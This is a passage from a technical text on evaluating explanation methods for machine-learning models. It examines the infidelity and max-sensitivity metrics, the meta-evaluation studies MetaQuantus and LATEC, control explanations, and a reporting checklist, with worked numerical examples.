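Yeh and colleagues tested a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers that were each more than 95 percent accurate. The first relied on the picture. It was 90 percent accurate with only the picture and 50 percent accurate, no better than guessing, with only the caption. The team randomised the picture 60 percent of the time for the second classifier, which made the caption the better guide. This classifier was 98 percent accurate with only the caption and 50 percent with only the picture.

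Sixteen people then saw images, the classifier's prediction and a heatmap, and judged which half the classifier had used. Each person did eight tasks, one for every combination of two classifiers and four explanations, so each explanation received 32 judgments. The counts in the last column below are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Accuracy of the judgments | Correct out of 32 |
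|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Optimised explanation | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Accuracy rises as infidelity falls, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that the metric generally agrees with human judgment. But the top three rows differ by only one judgment each. Someone guessing 32 times would get 16 right on average, give or take about three, so the results don't show that any of these three explanations helped. Three scores unrelated to accuracy would also fall into the right order one time in six. The evidence for agreement therefore comes almost entirely from the optimised explanation.

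That explanation had an unusual advantage because the team optimised it for perturbations that removed either the left or the right half of the image. These two perturbations do not overlap, so an explanation can predict both drops in the classifier's output exactly and have zero infidelity. If the calculation marks removed pixels with ones and the rest with zeros, and uses a pseudo-inverse, every pixel in a half receives the same score, which is the drop from removing that half divided by its number of pixels. The heatmap is then two flat blocks, and the stronger one marks the half that the classifier used.

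The participants were thus answering the same question that the heatmap encoded. This is good evidence that a low-infidelity explanation can help people when the perturbation matches what they want to know, but much weaker evidence that infidelity under another perturbation, such as small squares or Gaussian noise, would predict how well people understand a model.

### Scrambling the network

An explanation is supposed to describe a particular network, so it should change if someone randomises part of that network. Yeh and colleagues borrowed this check from earlier work. They randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 image classifier and calculated the rank correlation between the explanations from before and after the change. A low correlation is better.

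With signed scores, every explanation passed, with correlations of 0.17 for the gradient, 0.10 for the smoothed gradient, 0.18 for integrated gradients, 0.16 for its smoothed version and 0.13 for the explanation optimised for square removal. With absolute values, the first four correlations rose to between 0.57 and 0.62, but the last rose only to 0.28. The first four are probably high because randomising the last layer leaves the rest of the network intact, so the scores stay large around the same edges and shapes and mostly change sign.

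The optimised explanation also has by far the lowest infidelity of the five on ImageNet, and Yeh and colleagues take its low correlation as evidence that low infidelity means faithfulness. But an explanation made of random numbers would have a correlation of zero and pass perfectly. The optimised explanation is itself estimated from random perturbations, so sampling noise may account for part of its low correlation. The comparison also includes only one explanation with low infidelity and four that are almost tied, so it can't show whether infidelity ranks explanations correctly in general.

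### Reliability without an answer key

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, check whether a metric's scores stay the same when nothing important changes and change when something important does. This is a weaker test than checking whether the scores are correct. Their framework, MetaQuantus, covers ten metrics, including max-sensitivity and faithfulness correlation but not infidelity.

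A minor change leaves the predicted class the same. Typical settings are noise of up to 0.001 per pixel, or multiplying the network's weights by random factors that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 0.001. A disruptive change alters the predicted class, for example through noise of up to 1 per pixel or weight factors with a standard deviation of 2. After each change, the team recomputes the explanation and the metric's score, then calculates four quantities between 0 and 1:

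- Score similarity is the average p-value of a statistical test (the Wilcoxon signed-rank test) that compares the metric's scores before and after a minor change.
- Rank stability is how often an explanation method keeps its rank after a minor change.
- Score reaction is one minus the average p-value after a disruptive change.
- Direction is how often the explanation gets a worse score after a disruptive change than before.

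The table shows the ImageNet results for max-sensitivity. The last column gives the average result for a metric that returns random numbers. A p-value averages 0.5 when there is no real difference, and each of three explanation methods in random order keeps its rank a third of the time.

| Quantity | Max-sensitivity, pixels changed | Max-sensitivity, weights changed | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
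| Score similarity | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rank stability | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Score reaction | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Direction | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Max-sensitivity does well on rank stability, meaning that it nearly always ranks the three methods in the same order when the image or the network changes imperceptibly. Its overall score of 0.610 is practically the same as the Lipschitz estimate's 0.615. Faithfulness correlation scores 0.480, barely above what random numbers would score. Its rank stability is 0.34 when pixels change and 0.33 when weights change, so on a single image it reordered the three methods more or less at random.

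A metric that draws new random perturbations each time cannot reach a score of 1. When two sets of scores come from the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so score similarity averages 0.5 even if the minor change has no effect. The highest expected overall score for such a metric is therefore about 0.875.

The most surprising figure is the 0.02 for direction, which means that max-sensitivity rated the explanation as less stable in only 2 percent of cases after the team scrambled the weights. Its scores changed strongly, as the 1.00 above the 0.02 shows, but almost always towards greater stability. MetaQuantus counts this as a failure, although the scores may be right. A scrambled network may respond to its input more simply than a trained one, and its explanations may be steadier. If so, the test penalises max-sensitivity for failing to detect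 a bad model, which it was never meant to do.

Hedström and colleagues warn that a metric can be reliable without being valid, giving the same ranking every time while measuring the wrong thing. MetaQuantus can identify a metric that is too noisy to use, but a metric that passes its tests may still rank explanations incorrectly.

### Agreement across twenty metrics

If several metrics measure the same property, they should rank explanation methods similarly. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* with a benchmark called LATEC. It applies 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to photographs, medical scans, satellite images, three-dimensional volumes and point clouds, using three network architectures for each type of input. This gives 7,560 combinations with about 50 scores each. Infidelity is one of the benchmark's eleven faithfulness metrics,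 and max-sensitivity is one of its six robustness metrics.

For each explanation method, the team collected the ranks from the metrics in one group and tested whether they varied significantly less than random ranks would. With 14 methods in random order, the standard deviation of a rank is about four places. The test has a 10 percent error rate, so unrelated metrics would seem to agree about one time in ten.

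On images, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases about KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients, which resembles integrated gradients but averages over many baselines. They agreed in only about 27 percent of cases about occlusion, input × gradient, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM. Occlusion could therefore receive almost any rank when evaluated with a single faithfulness metric, depending on the metric. The amount of disagreement hardly varied between datasets or architectures, so changing the model is unlikely to resolve it.

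Metrics that agree can also be wrong. The three complexity metrics in LATEC, which are meant to reward concise explanations, agreed almost perfectly. But they rated heatmaps that highlight one compact region as more complex than scattered ones, which Klein and colleagues think is wrong. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so none of them accounts for whether the highlighted pixels are next to each other.

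Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics, ranking the methods under each one, and reporting the average rank together with its spread. The spread is useful because it shows where the metrics conflict. The average is harder to interpret because it mostly reflects which kinds of metric researchers have invented most often. At least six of the eleven faithfulness metrics remove or restore features in order of importance, so that approach counts at least six times in the average, while infidelity counts once.

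LATEC also includes a test of smoothing, in which SmoothGrad mainly made the heatmaps less complex and did not substantially improve faithfulness or robustness. This is compatible with the improvements that Yeh and colleagues found, because LATEC's results cover whole groups of metrics, and an improvement in one metric may not show when it is grouped with ten others.

### Explanations as predictors

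Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, compare the metrics with a test of how well a model's predictions can be rebuilt from an explanation. This should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its features. They applied this test to SHAP, LIME and two methods that draw a curve of each feature's effect, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE).

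SHAP and LIME score each input separately, so the team first turned their scores into curves. For each feature, it sorted the inputs into 20 bins by the feature's value and averaged the feature's scores in each bin. The team then predicted the model's output for a new input by reading each feature's curve at the input's value and adding up the readings. It measured the quality of an explanation by R², the share of the variation in the model's output that these predictions reproduce on unseen data. R² was 0.80 for SHAP, 0.71 for ALE, 0.70 for PDP and 0.54 for LIME. When the team shuffled the heights of the curves, SHAP's R² fell to −0.42, worse than always predicting the average, so the measure depends on the content of the explanation.

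The team then computed five established metrics on the same explanations. They drew 50 Gaussian perturbations with a scale of 0.2 standard deviations for infidelity, and 20 perturbations with a radius of 0.1 standard deviations for max-sensitivity. Selbæk and Hammer describe these settings as defaults from the original papers, but Yeh and colleagues drew more perturbations for both metrics and used different kinds for infidelity.

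The table shows the rank correlation of each metric with R². The pooled figure is the correlation across all explanations of all models on all 13 real datasets. The other figure is the average of 1,040 correlations, each across only the four explanations of the same model on the same data.

| Metric | Pooled correlation | Correlation within each case |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.63 | 0.45 |
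| Max-sensitivity | −0.24 | 0.04 |

The pooled figure for infidelity has little meaning, because infidelity depends on the units of the output and R² does not. Suppose a model that outputs probabilities has two explanations with infidelities of 0.01 and 0.02 and R² values of 0.5 and 0.4, and a model that outputs house prices has two with infidelities of 100 and 200 and R² values of 0.9 and 0.8. For each model, the two measures rank the explanations in the same order. But if all four explanations are pooled and ranked from best to worst on each measure, the rank correlation is −0.6, because the house-price explanations have both the higher R² and the higher infidelity.

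The within-case correlation is the relevant one for choosing an explanation method. With four methods, a correlation of 0.4 can mean that one method drops two places and two others each move up one, which leaves four of the six pairs in the same order. Max-sensitivity has practically no correlation with R² within a case, as expected for a metric that does not use the model's output.

The reported uncertainty range for infidelity, 0.40 to 0.46, is probably too narrow because it treats the 1,040 cases as independent, although many of them share a dataset. Selbæk and Hammer warn against this elsewhere in the paper.

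### Damaging an explanation on purpose

Selbæk and Hammer also built pairs of explanations whose correct order they knew. They added random noise to an explanation's curves, with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times each curve's amplitude. In the most severe version, they shuffled the heights of each curve, so that the same effects appeared at the wrong feature values. A good metric should prefer the intact explanation every time, while random choice would pick it half the time.

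| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| R² of the rebuilt predictions | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Infidelity | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.35 |

The shuffled explanation got a better infidelity score than the intact one about two times out of three. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a metric with this result does not measure faithfulness. They say infidelity fails because it mostly tests the sizes of the attribution scores, which shuffling does not change.

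A mismatch of units could also produce this result. The height of a curve is a global score, but infidelity with Gaussian noise requires a local one, which here is the slope of the curve. The paper does not describe converting heights to slopes, and its remark about sizes suggests that the heights were used in the formula without conversion.

A one-feature model shows what would happen in that case. Let f(x) = x, where x has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correct curve is c(x) = x, with a slope of 1. A perturbation I lowers the output by exactly I, so the slope has an infidelity of zero. If we use the height c(x) as the score instead, the predicted drop is I·c(x). Averaged over all inputs, the infidelity is then

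0.2² · (mean of c² + 1)

The intact curve has a mean square of 1, which gives an infidelity of 0.080. Adding noise makes the heights larger, so infidelity rises. Shuffling makes them slightly smaller, because the curve joins a limited number of points with straight lines. Halfway between two unrelated heights, the line is at their average, which tends to be closer to zero. This reduces the mean square to about 2/3.

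| Damage to the curve | Infidelity in the example | Share ranked correctly in the study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.080 | – |
| Noise 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.76 |
| Noise 1 | 0.107 | 0.89 |
| Noise 2 | 0.187 | 0.96 |
| Shuffled | 0.067 | 0.35 |

The example reproduces the whole pattern, including the preference for the shuffled curve. An explanation that is zero everywhere would do even better, with an infidelity of 0.040. If the evaluator used the slopes, the intact curve would have an infidelity of zero and every damaged version would score worse. The experiment's results may therefore come from using infidelity incorrectly rather than from a fault in its definition. Rerunning the experiment with slopes would show which explanation is right.

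The same mismatch would cast doubt on the correlation of 0.43. LIME's fitting procedure makes its scores too small in this study, so a formula that rewards small scores would tend to give LIME the best infidelity, although it has the worst R². Selbæk and Hammer take 0.43 to mean that infidelity and R² tend to agree. That is correct only if they reversed the sign of metrics for which lower is better, which they do not state. Without the reversal, 0.43 means that the two metrics tend to disagree.

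Max-sensitivity passed this test at every level of damage, but for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. Noise and shuffling both make a curve jagged, so a small step in the input changes the curve's value more. The test doesn't include turning curves upside down or flattening them. Turning every curve upside down would make the explanation completely wrong but leave its max-sensitivity unchanged, and flat curves, like any constant explanation, would get a perfect score.

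### Three explanations for a disagreement

Two metrics can disagree because at least one is a noisy estimate, because they measure different things, or because one is faulty. Each cause calls for a different response, and a low correlation alone does not distinguish them.

Running each metric twice with new random draws shows how much of a disagreement between two metrics could be noise. If one metric's two runs correlate at r₁ and the other's at r₂, metrics that measure exactly the same thing will correlate with each other at only about √(r₁·r₂). With r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.8, for example, this ceiling is 0.63, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would not indicate a real difference, but 0.1 would. More draws raise the ceiling, so a disagreement caused by noise should shrink. Faithfulness correlation in MetaQuantus is evidently noisy on single images. In the study by Selbæk and Hammer, each infidelity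 score averages 50 perturbations at each of 200 inputs, so noise probably explains little of the disagreement.

Metrics that measure different things will disagree even when every score is exact. Shanklin and colleagues construct an example with four features, each either on or off. With all four on, the model's output is 20. Switching off one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They score three explanations with infidelity, removing one feature at a time, and with two metrics that use only each explanation's two highest-scoring features. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only those two stay on, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only those two are switched off.

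| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric has a different winner, even though no sampling is involved. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But its top two features alone produce an output of only 1, because they have little effect without the others. All nine numbers are correct, and the three metrics measure different things about the same model.

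Shanklin and colleagues argue that most disagreement between faithfulness metrics arises because the metrics test different readings of an explanation. A list of scores could be a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking of the features, or a way to select the most important ones, and each reading needs its own test. They reject two other possible causes for the eight metrics they analyse. The first is that researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness, some requiring the explanation to match the model's internal computation and others only its output. They reject this because all eight metrics judge an explanation by the model's outputs. The second is that the metrics are imperfect measurements of one agreed quantity. They reject this because each metric has its own exact formula, so better measurement would not make them agree.

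This argument is convincing for the metrics as their inventors define them. It is less complete in practice, where the number of draws, the units and the library's default settings also affect the ranking. It also makes LATEC's average rank look less attractive, since averaging ranks from metrics that measure different properties doesn't show how well an explanation does on any one of them.

Showing that a metric is faulty requires a case where the property it is supposed to measure is already known. A linear model is such a case for both metrics, because its coefficients must score exactly zero on each. If they don't, the code or the units are wrong. Damaged explanations can also serve as tests if the damage affects the property being measured. Failing to detect an upside-down curve is a serious defect in a faithfulness metric but is expected of a stability metric.

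Selbæk and Hammer cite a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in which several widely used fidelity metrics failed to recover the correct scores even for transparent models, where the right answers are known. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some of these metrics are not reliable enough for real use.

### Whether a correct explanation helps people

A metric can rank explanations correctly and still give a high score to one that nobody can use. Selbæk and Hammer give the example of an explanation that spreads its information over forty features, which could rebuild the model's predictions very well but be useless to a practitioner. They regard their test as an automatic version of simulatability, in which people try to predict a model's behaviour from its explanations. The automatic version is cheaper and more consistent, but it measures what a formula can extract from an explanation,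 not what a person understands.

The study with birds and frogs is a small example of the test with people. In it, lower infidelity made a detectable difference only when the heatmap showed the answer directly.

An applicant refused a loan faces a similar problem. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but only when they occur together. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 points each, so a notice that lists two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would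 give the applicant no reason to check it.

The infidelity ranking of the two notices depends on how many factors the evaluator removes at once, so it does not settle which notice is better. If the evaluator removes one factor at a time, the best explanation is (4, 4, 3, 2.5), with an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley scores have an infidelity of 2. If the evaluator removes all four factors at once, the Shapley scores correctly predict a drop of 9.5 and have an infidelity of zero, while the other explanation predicts 13.5 and has an infidelity of 16.

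The most useful notice would name the missed payment and either one of the two interacting factors, because fixing that pair would gain the applicant 7 points. Neither explanation leads to this notice. Fixing the two factors selected using the Shapley scores would gain 5.5 points. Fixing the two highest-scoring factors in the other explanation would gain only 4, because both belong to the same joint effect. Finding the best pair requires knowing that the two factors interact, which a list with one score per feature cannot show, however low its infidelity.

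## Comparing explanation methods with the two scores and reporting the result

An evaluator comparing explanation methods should make most choices before computing any scores, because a choice made afterwards can determine the winner.

### Settling the test in advance

The first step is to write down who will use the explanation and for what. Suppose a hospital wants heatmaps that show radiologists which part of a chest X-ray led a classifier to report a nodule. The radiologists want to know how the output would change without a particular patch, so a suitable perturbation for infidelity replaces nodule-sized patches with blurred surroundings. They also want heatmaps that scanner noise does not alter, so the radius for max-sensitivity should match the size of that noise.

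The evaluator then fixes the perturbations, baseline, radius, norms, scaling and number of draws. Changing the perturbations reversed the ranking in the earlier product example, so someone who tries several settings and reports one can unintentionally choose which method wins. If the settings need tuning, the evaluator can tune them on images not used in the final comparison.

The explanations themselves also need enough computation, or a method may score poorly only because it ran with too few steps. Sarpong and Commey advise checking each approximation against one that uses more computation before concluding that two methods disagree. In one of their examples, integrated gradients with 200 steps differs by less than 1 percent from the version with 2,000 steps.

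### Control explanations

Controls are explanations that contain no information about the model, so their scores show what a useless explanation would get. Three are easy to add. The zero control gives every feature an attribution of 0, the constant control gives every feature an attribution of 1, and the random control draws new attributions each time it runs.

| Control | Infidelity | Max-sensitivity, explanations rescaled to unit length |
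|---|---|---|
| Zero | The average squared drop in output, E[Δ²] | Undefined (0 without rescaling) |
| Constant | At most E[Δ²] after optimal scaling | 0 |
| Random, positive and negative | Above E[Δ²] on average; usually just below it after optimal scaling | About 1.41 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | Often close to the constant control after optimal scaling | About 0.71 |

The values for the random controls assume many features. Scores between 0 and 1 give a lower max-sensitivity because two vectors of positive numbers always point partly in the same direction.

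The controls can expose mistakes in the code. The zero control's infidelity depends only on the model runs, so the evaluator can calculate it separately. In the product example with removals, it must be 36. If a random control has a max-sensitivity of zero, the code is probably resetting the seed at each call, which turns the control into a constant. If an explanation has a higher infidelity than the zero control on the same draws after optimal scaling, something is wrong with the scaling, because a scaling factor of zero would have matched the control's score.

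The controls also serve as baselines for the real methods. Under square removal, a constant explanation predicts that the output falls in proportion to the area of the square. If a heatmap's infidelity is no lower than the constant explanation's, its information about where the important pixels are has not improved its predictions.

*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports such a failure for a detector of AI-generated and edited images. On 184 images, integrated gradients had an infidelity of 3.31. Two versions of Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from a network's internal activations and their gradients, had 2.14 and 1.22. All three methods predicted the output worse than the constant controls, which ignored the image and had an infidelity of about 1.1 to 1.2. The best method's gap is small enough to be chance. The larger gaps could come from attribution scores that are too large overall,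 which the evaluator can check by repeating the test with optimal scaling.

The three methods had max-sensitivities of 0.91 to 1.09 under noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0 for the constant controls. The paper concludes that the noise reorders the pixels almost arbitrarily. A random control would test this claim directly by showing what score an arbitrary reordering gets.

A single random explanation is a weak reference because it may be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, propose a control that reverses the explanation's ranking instead. The feature with the smallest attribution gets the largest, the second smallest gets the second largest, and so on, so (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1). They measured each explanation's quality by its margin over this control. On a dataset with ten features, they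 tried all 3,628,800 possible rankings. Margins over the reversed control put 85 percent of pairs of rankings in the same order as the original quality scores, and matching this took more than six random explanations.

Their tests did not include infidelity, but the reversed control also works for it. In the product example, the control changes the gradient from (3, 2) to (2, 3) and raises its infidelity from 12 to 20.7. They also suggest reversing the sign of every score as a shortcut, but this fails under optimal scaling. A negative scaling factor undoes the sign change, so the control gets exactly the same infidelity as the original.

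Eiras-Franco and colleagues did not compare stability metrics with a random explanation, because those metrics evaluate a method rather than a single list of scores. An evaluator can avoid this problem by treating the constant and random controls as methods and rerunning them at every perturbed input.

### The same inputs, with intervals

Every method should be tested on the same images with the same perturbations and noise. Comparing the methods image by image then removes much of the variation between easy and hard images. Suppose method A has infidelities of 1, 4, 9 and 2 on four images, and method B has 0.8, 3.7, 8.5 and 1.8. The averages are 4.0 and 3.7. If we treat the two sets as unrelated, the difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 2.5, so it could easily be due to chance. But B is better on every image, and if we pair the scores by image, the standard error of the average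 difference is only 0.07.

With more images, a bootstrap gives an interval for the average difference. The evaluator draws a new sample from the original images, with repeats allowed, recalculates the average difference, and does this a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

Running the whole comparison with five seeds shows how much the scores depend on the random draws. The sample is still 50 images, not 250, so the bootstrap should keep all the results for one image together. More draws reduce the variation between seeds, but only more images reduce the uncertainty about new images. For max-sensitivity, random draws tend to miss the worst point, and neither interval corrects for this, so every method needs the same number of draws.

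### Choosing between pairs of scores

Each method has two scores, and the simplest way to compare methods is to discard any that another beats on both. The table shows four of the local explanations that Yeh and colleagues tested on MNIST.

| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity | Beaten on both scores by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 | All three others |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.23 | 1.84 | Smoothed integrated gradients |
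| Smoothed integrated gradients | 0.22 | 1.52 | None |
| Noisy-baseline optimum | 0.35 | 0.51 | None |

Only the last two methods remain. The case for ruling out the gradient is strong, but the smoothed gradient is worse on max-sensitivity by only 0.01, and the scores are averages over 50 images, reported without confidence intervals. If the true order on max-sensitivity were reversed, the smoothed gradient would remain too.

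The noisy-baseline optimum also has an advantage on infidelity because it is derived from the same kind of perturbation that the test uses. Repeating the test with a second kind of perturbation would show how much of its lead remains.

A constant explanation would also remain, because its max-sensitivity is zero and no method can score lower. The evaluator should therefore first discard methods that do not have clearly lower infidelity than the controls, then compare the rest.

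The choice between the last two explanations depends on whether stability or accuracy matters more. Smoothed integrated gradients is more stable. Its heatmap turns by about 13 degrees at the worst sampled point, compared with about 20 degrees for the noisy-baseline optimum, when max-sensitivity is converted to an angle. The noisy-baseline optimum predicts the model better, with a typical error in the predicted change (the square root of infidelity) of 0.71, compared with 1.23 for smoothed integrated gradients.

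The hospital can state its preference by setting a limit on one score and minimising the other. If it decides that a heatmap may turn by at most 18 degrees, the limit on max-sensitivity is about 0.31 and smoothed integrated gradients is the best choice. If it allows 25 degrees, the limit is about 0.43 and the noisy-baseline optimum is the best choice. The hospital should set the limit before seeing the scores, based on how much change would mislead a radiologist.

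### Why adding the scores does not work

Adding the two scores seems to avoid this choice. The sum is 0.22 + 1.52 = 1.74 for smoothed integrated gradients and 0.35 + 0.51 = 0.86 for the noisy-baseline optimum, so the noisy-baseline optimum ranks first.

But infidelity is in squared units of the model's output. If we divide all the network's logits by 3, it still predicts the same class for every image, and the max-sensitivities stay the same because the explanations have unit length. The infidelities fall to 0.17 and 0.06, a ninth of what they were. The sums are now 0.39 and 0.41, so smoothed integrated gradients scores better, although neither explanation has become better or worse relative to the model.

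A weighted sum of the two scores has the same problem, because any choice of weights sets a conversion between their units. Here the top-ranked method changes when the weight on infidelity falls below about 0.13.

Rescaling each score so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1 removes the units, but the result then depends on which methods are compared. With the gradient as the third method, the noisy-baseline optimum beats smoothed integrated gradients 0.20 to 0.28 (lower is better). If we replace the gradient with a method that scores 0.40 on max-sensitivity and 10 on infidelity, smoothed integrated gradients wins 0.11 to 0.72.

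### Combining several explanations

The evaluator can combine methods instead of picking one. Decker and colleagues take a weighted average of several explanations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For each input, they look for the weights that give the average the best score on a chosen criterion.

Choosing the weights for combining methods to minimize infidelity is again a least-squares problem, but with one unknown per method instead of one per feature. In the product example, the gradient is (3, 2), with an infidelity of 12, and integrated gradients gives (1.5, 1), with an infidelity of 6. Weighting them 1/3 and 2/3 gives (2, 4/3), whose infidelity of 4 is the lowest possible for any explanation.

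The team proves a formula that shows where the gain comes from. If the weights are ωᵢ and the combined explanation is Φ̄, then

INFD(Φ̄) = Σ ωᵢ·INFD(Φᵢ) − Σ ωᵢ·E[(IᵀΦᵢ − IᵀΦ̄)²]

The first term is the weighted average of the individual infidelities, here 12/3 + 2·6/3 = 8. The second measures how much the methods' predictions differ from the combined prediction, and is 4 here. Combining methods therefore helps most when their predictions differ. On the draws used to fit them, the best weights do at least as well as the best single method, since that method could receive all the weight. This may not hold on new draws, so the team fitted the weights on 50 draws and tested them on 200 others.

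On ImageNet with a ResNet18 network, the combination optimised for infidelity scored 2.60, compared with 2.92 for SmoothGrad, the best single method. The combination optimised for average sensitivity had a max-sensitivity of 0.51, compared with 0.61 for Guided Backpropagation. The two experiments used different sets of seven methods, so their infidelity and max-sensitivity scores cannot be paired. The CIFAR-10 comparison used the same six methods for both scores.

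| Explanation, CIFAR-10 | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.978 | 3.736 |
| VarGrad | 0.953 | 3.607 |
| Equal-weight average of six methods | 0.699 | 3.802 |
| Combination optimised for both criteria | 0.657 | 3.538 |

The last combination beats all six methods on both scores, but not on every dataset. On a set of blood-cell images, the plain gradient has slightly lower infidelity, 11.60 against 11.80.

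To optimise both criteria, the team minimised the sum of infidelity and average sensitivity. It first divided each by the size of its matrix in the optimisation problem, to make the two comparable. This is practical, but it weights the two criteria by a formula rather than by a user's needs.

An explanation optimised for a criterion will do well on it, so a good score on that criterion is weak evidence of general quality. Decker and colleagues therefore also used ROAD, a test that removes the highest-scoring pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. A larger fall is better. When they removed the top 30 percent of pixels, confidence fell by 6.12 for the combination optimised for infidelity and by 6.79 for VarGrad alone, so optimising for one measure of faithfulness produced an explanation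 that did worse than a single method on another measure. The combination optimised for stability did best, with a fall of 7.17.

The combination optimised for infidelity still ranked first when the team replaced pixels with zeros or the image mean instead of blurred values. This result is weaker evidence because only the replacement values changed, not the formula. The final test should change both, and the evaluator should choose it in advance.

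Stability needs an additional check because the best weights vary greatly from image to image. The published formula for average sensitivity keeps the weights fixed when it perturbs the image. A user explaining the perturbed image would calculate new weights, so the heatmap could change more than the score indicates. To measure the stability of the whole procedure, the evaluator would have to recalculate the weights for every perturbed input.

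### What a report must state

Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies in July 2026, which they say is not an agreed standard. It covers the model, the features, the baseline, and the method's settings and known weaknesses. It also requires at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, but it does not require control explanations.

One of their examples shows why controls matter. For a model that predicts loan defaults, they report an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise of 0.1, but no stability metric. The typical error in the predicted probability is the square root of the infidelity, or about 0.11. If the noise usually moves the probability by less than that, an explanation with all scores at zero would have lower infidelity.

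Adding controls and the settings of both metrics to their checklist gives the following list:

- The purpose of the explanation, the model, the inputs and the output, including whether it is a logit or a probability.
- What counts as a feature, and whether the scores are local or global, and signed or absolute.
- The explanation method's baseline, number of steps or samples, and random seeds.
- For infidelity, the perturbations, the number of draws and any scaling.
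- For max-sensitivity, the radius, the scale of the inputs, the norms, any rescaling, and the number of draws or the search method.
- The scores of the controls, and whether the explanation changes when the evaluator randomises the network.
- Both scores for every method, with intervals and a note of which direction is better. Shanklin and colleagues, for example, reverse the sign of infidelity so that higher values are better.
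- Anything the evaluator optimised or chose after seeing scores, and the known weaknesses of the method.

The table applies this list to the CIFAR-10 result from Decker and colleagues.

| Item | Stated in the paper | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model, inputs and output | ResNet18, 500 images | Logit or probability |
| Features and scores | Pixels; absolute values divided by the largest | – |
| Explanation settings | Captum implementations | Baselines, steps, samples and seeds |
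| Infidelity | Blurs 20 percent of the image; 200 draws; the normalisation from Yeh and colleagues' code | Strength of the blur; whether the pixels are adjacent |
| Max-sensitivity | Uniform noise of up to 0.1; 200 draws; Quantus | Scale of the pixels; version of Quantus |
| Controls | Two simple ways of averaging the methods | Constant, zero and random explanations; randomised network |
| Intervals | Standard deviations for computing times | Intervals for the scores |
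| Optimisation | Criteria, and separate draws for fitting and testing | – |

The team published its code, so readers may be able to recover some of the missing settings. The output was probably a logit, because infidelity after optimal scaling cannot exceed 1 for probabilities, and these values are above 3.

The missing constant control matters more. Every perturbation blurs the same share of the image, so a constant explanation, after scaling, always predicts the average drop. Its infidelity equals the variance of the drops, which the paper does not report, so readers cannot tell whether any heatmap predicts the output better than a constant one. The combination's lead over VarGrad on infidelity is only 2 percent, and readers cannot rule out chance without an interval for the paired difference. Its lead on max-sensitivity, 0.657 against 0.953, is much larger and more likely to hold on other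 images.
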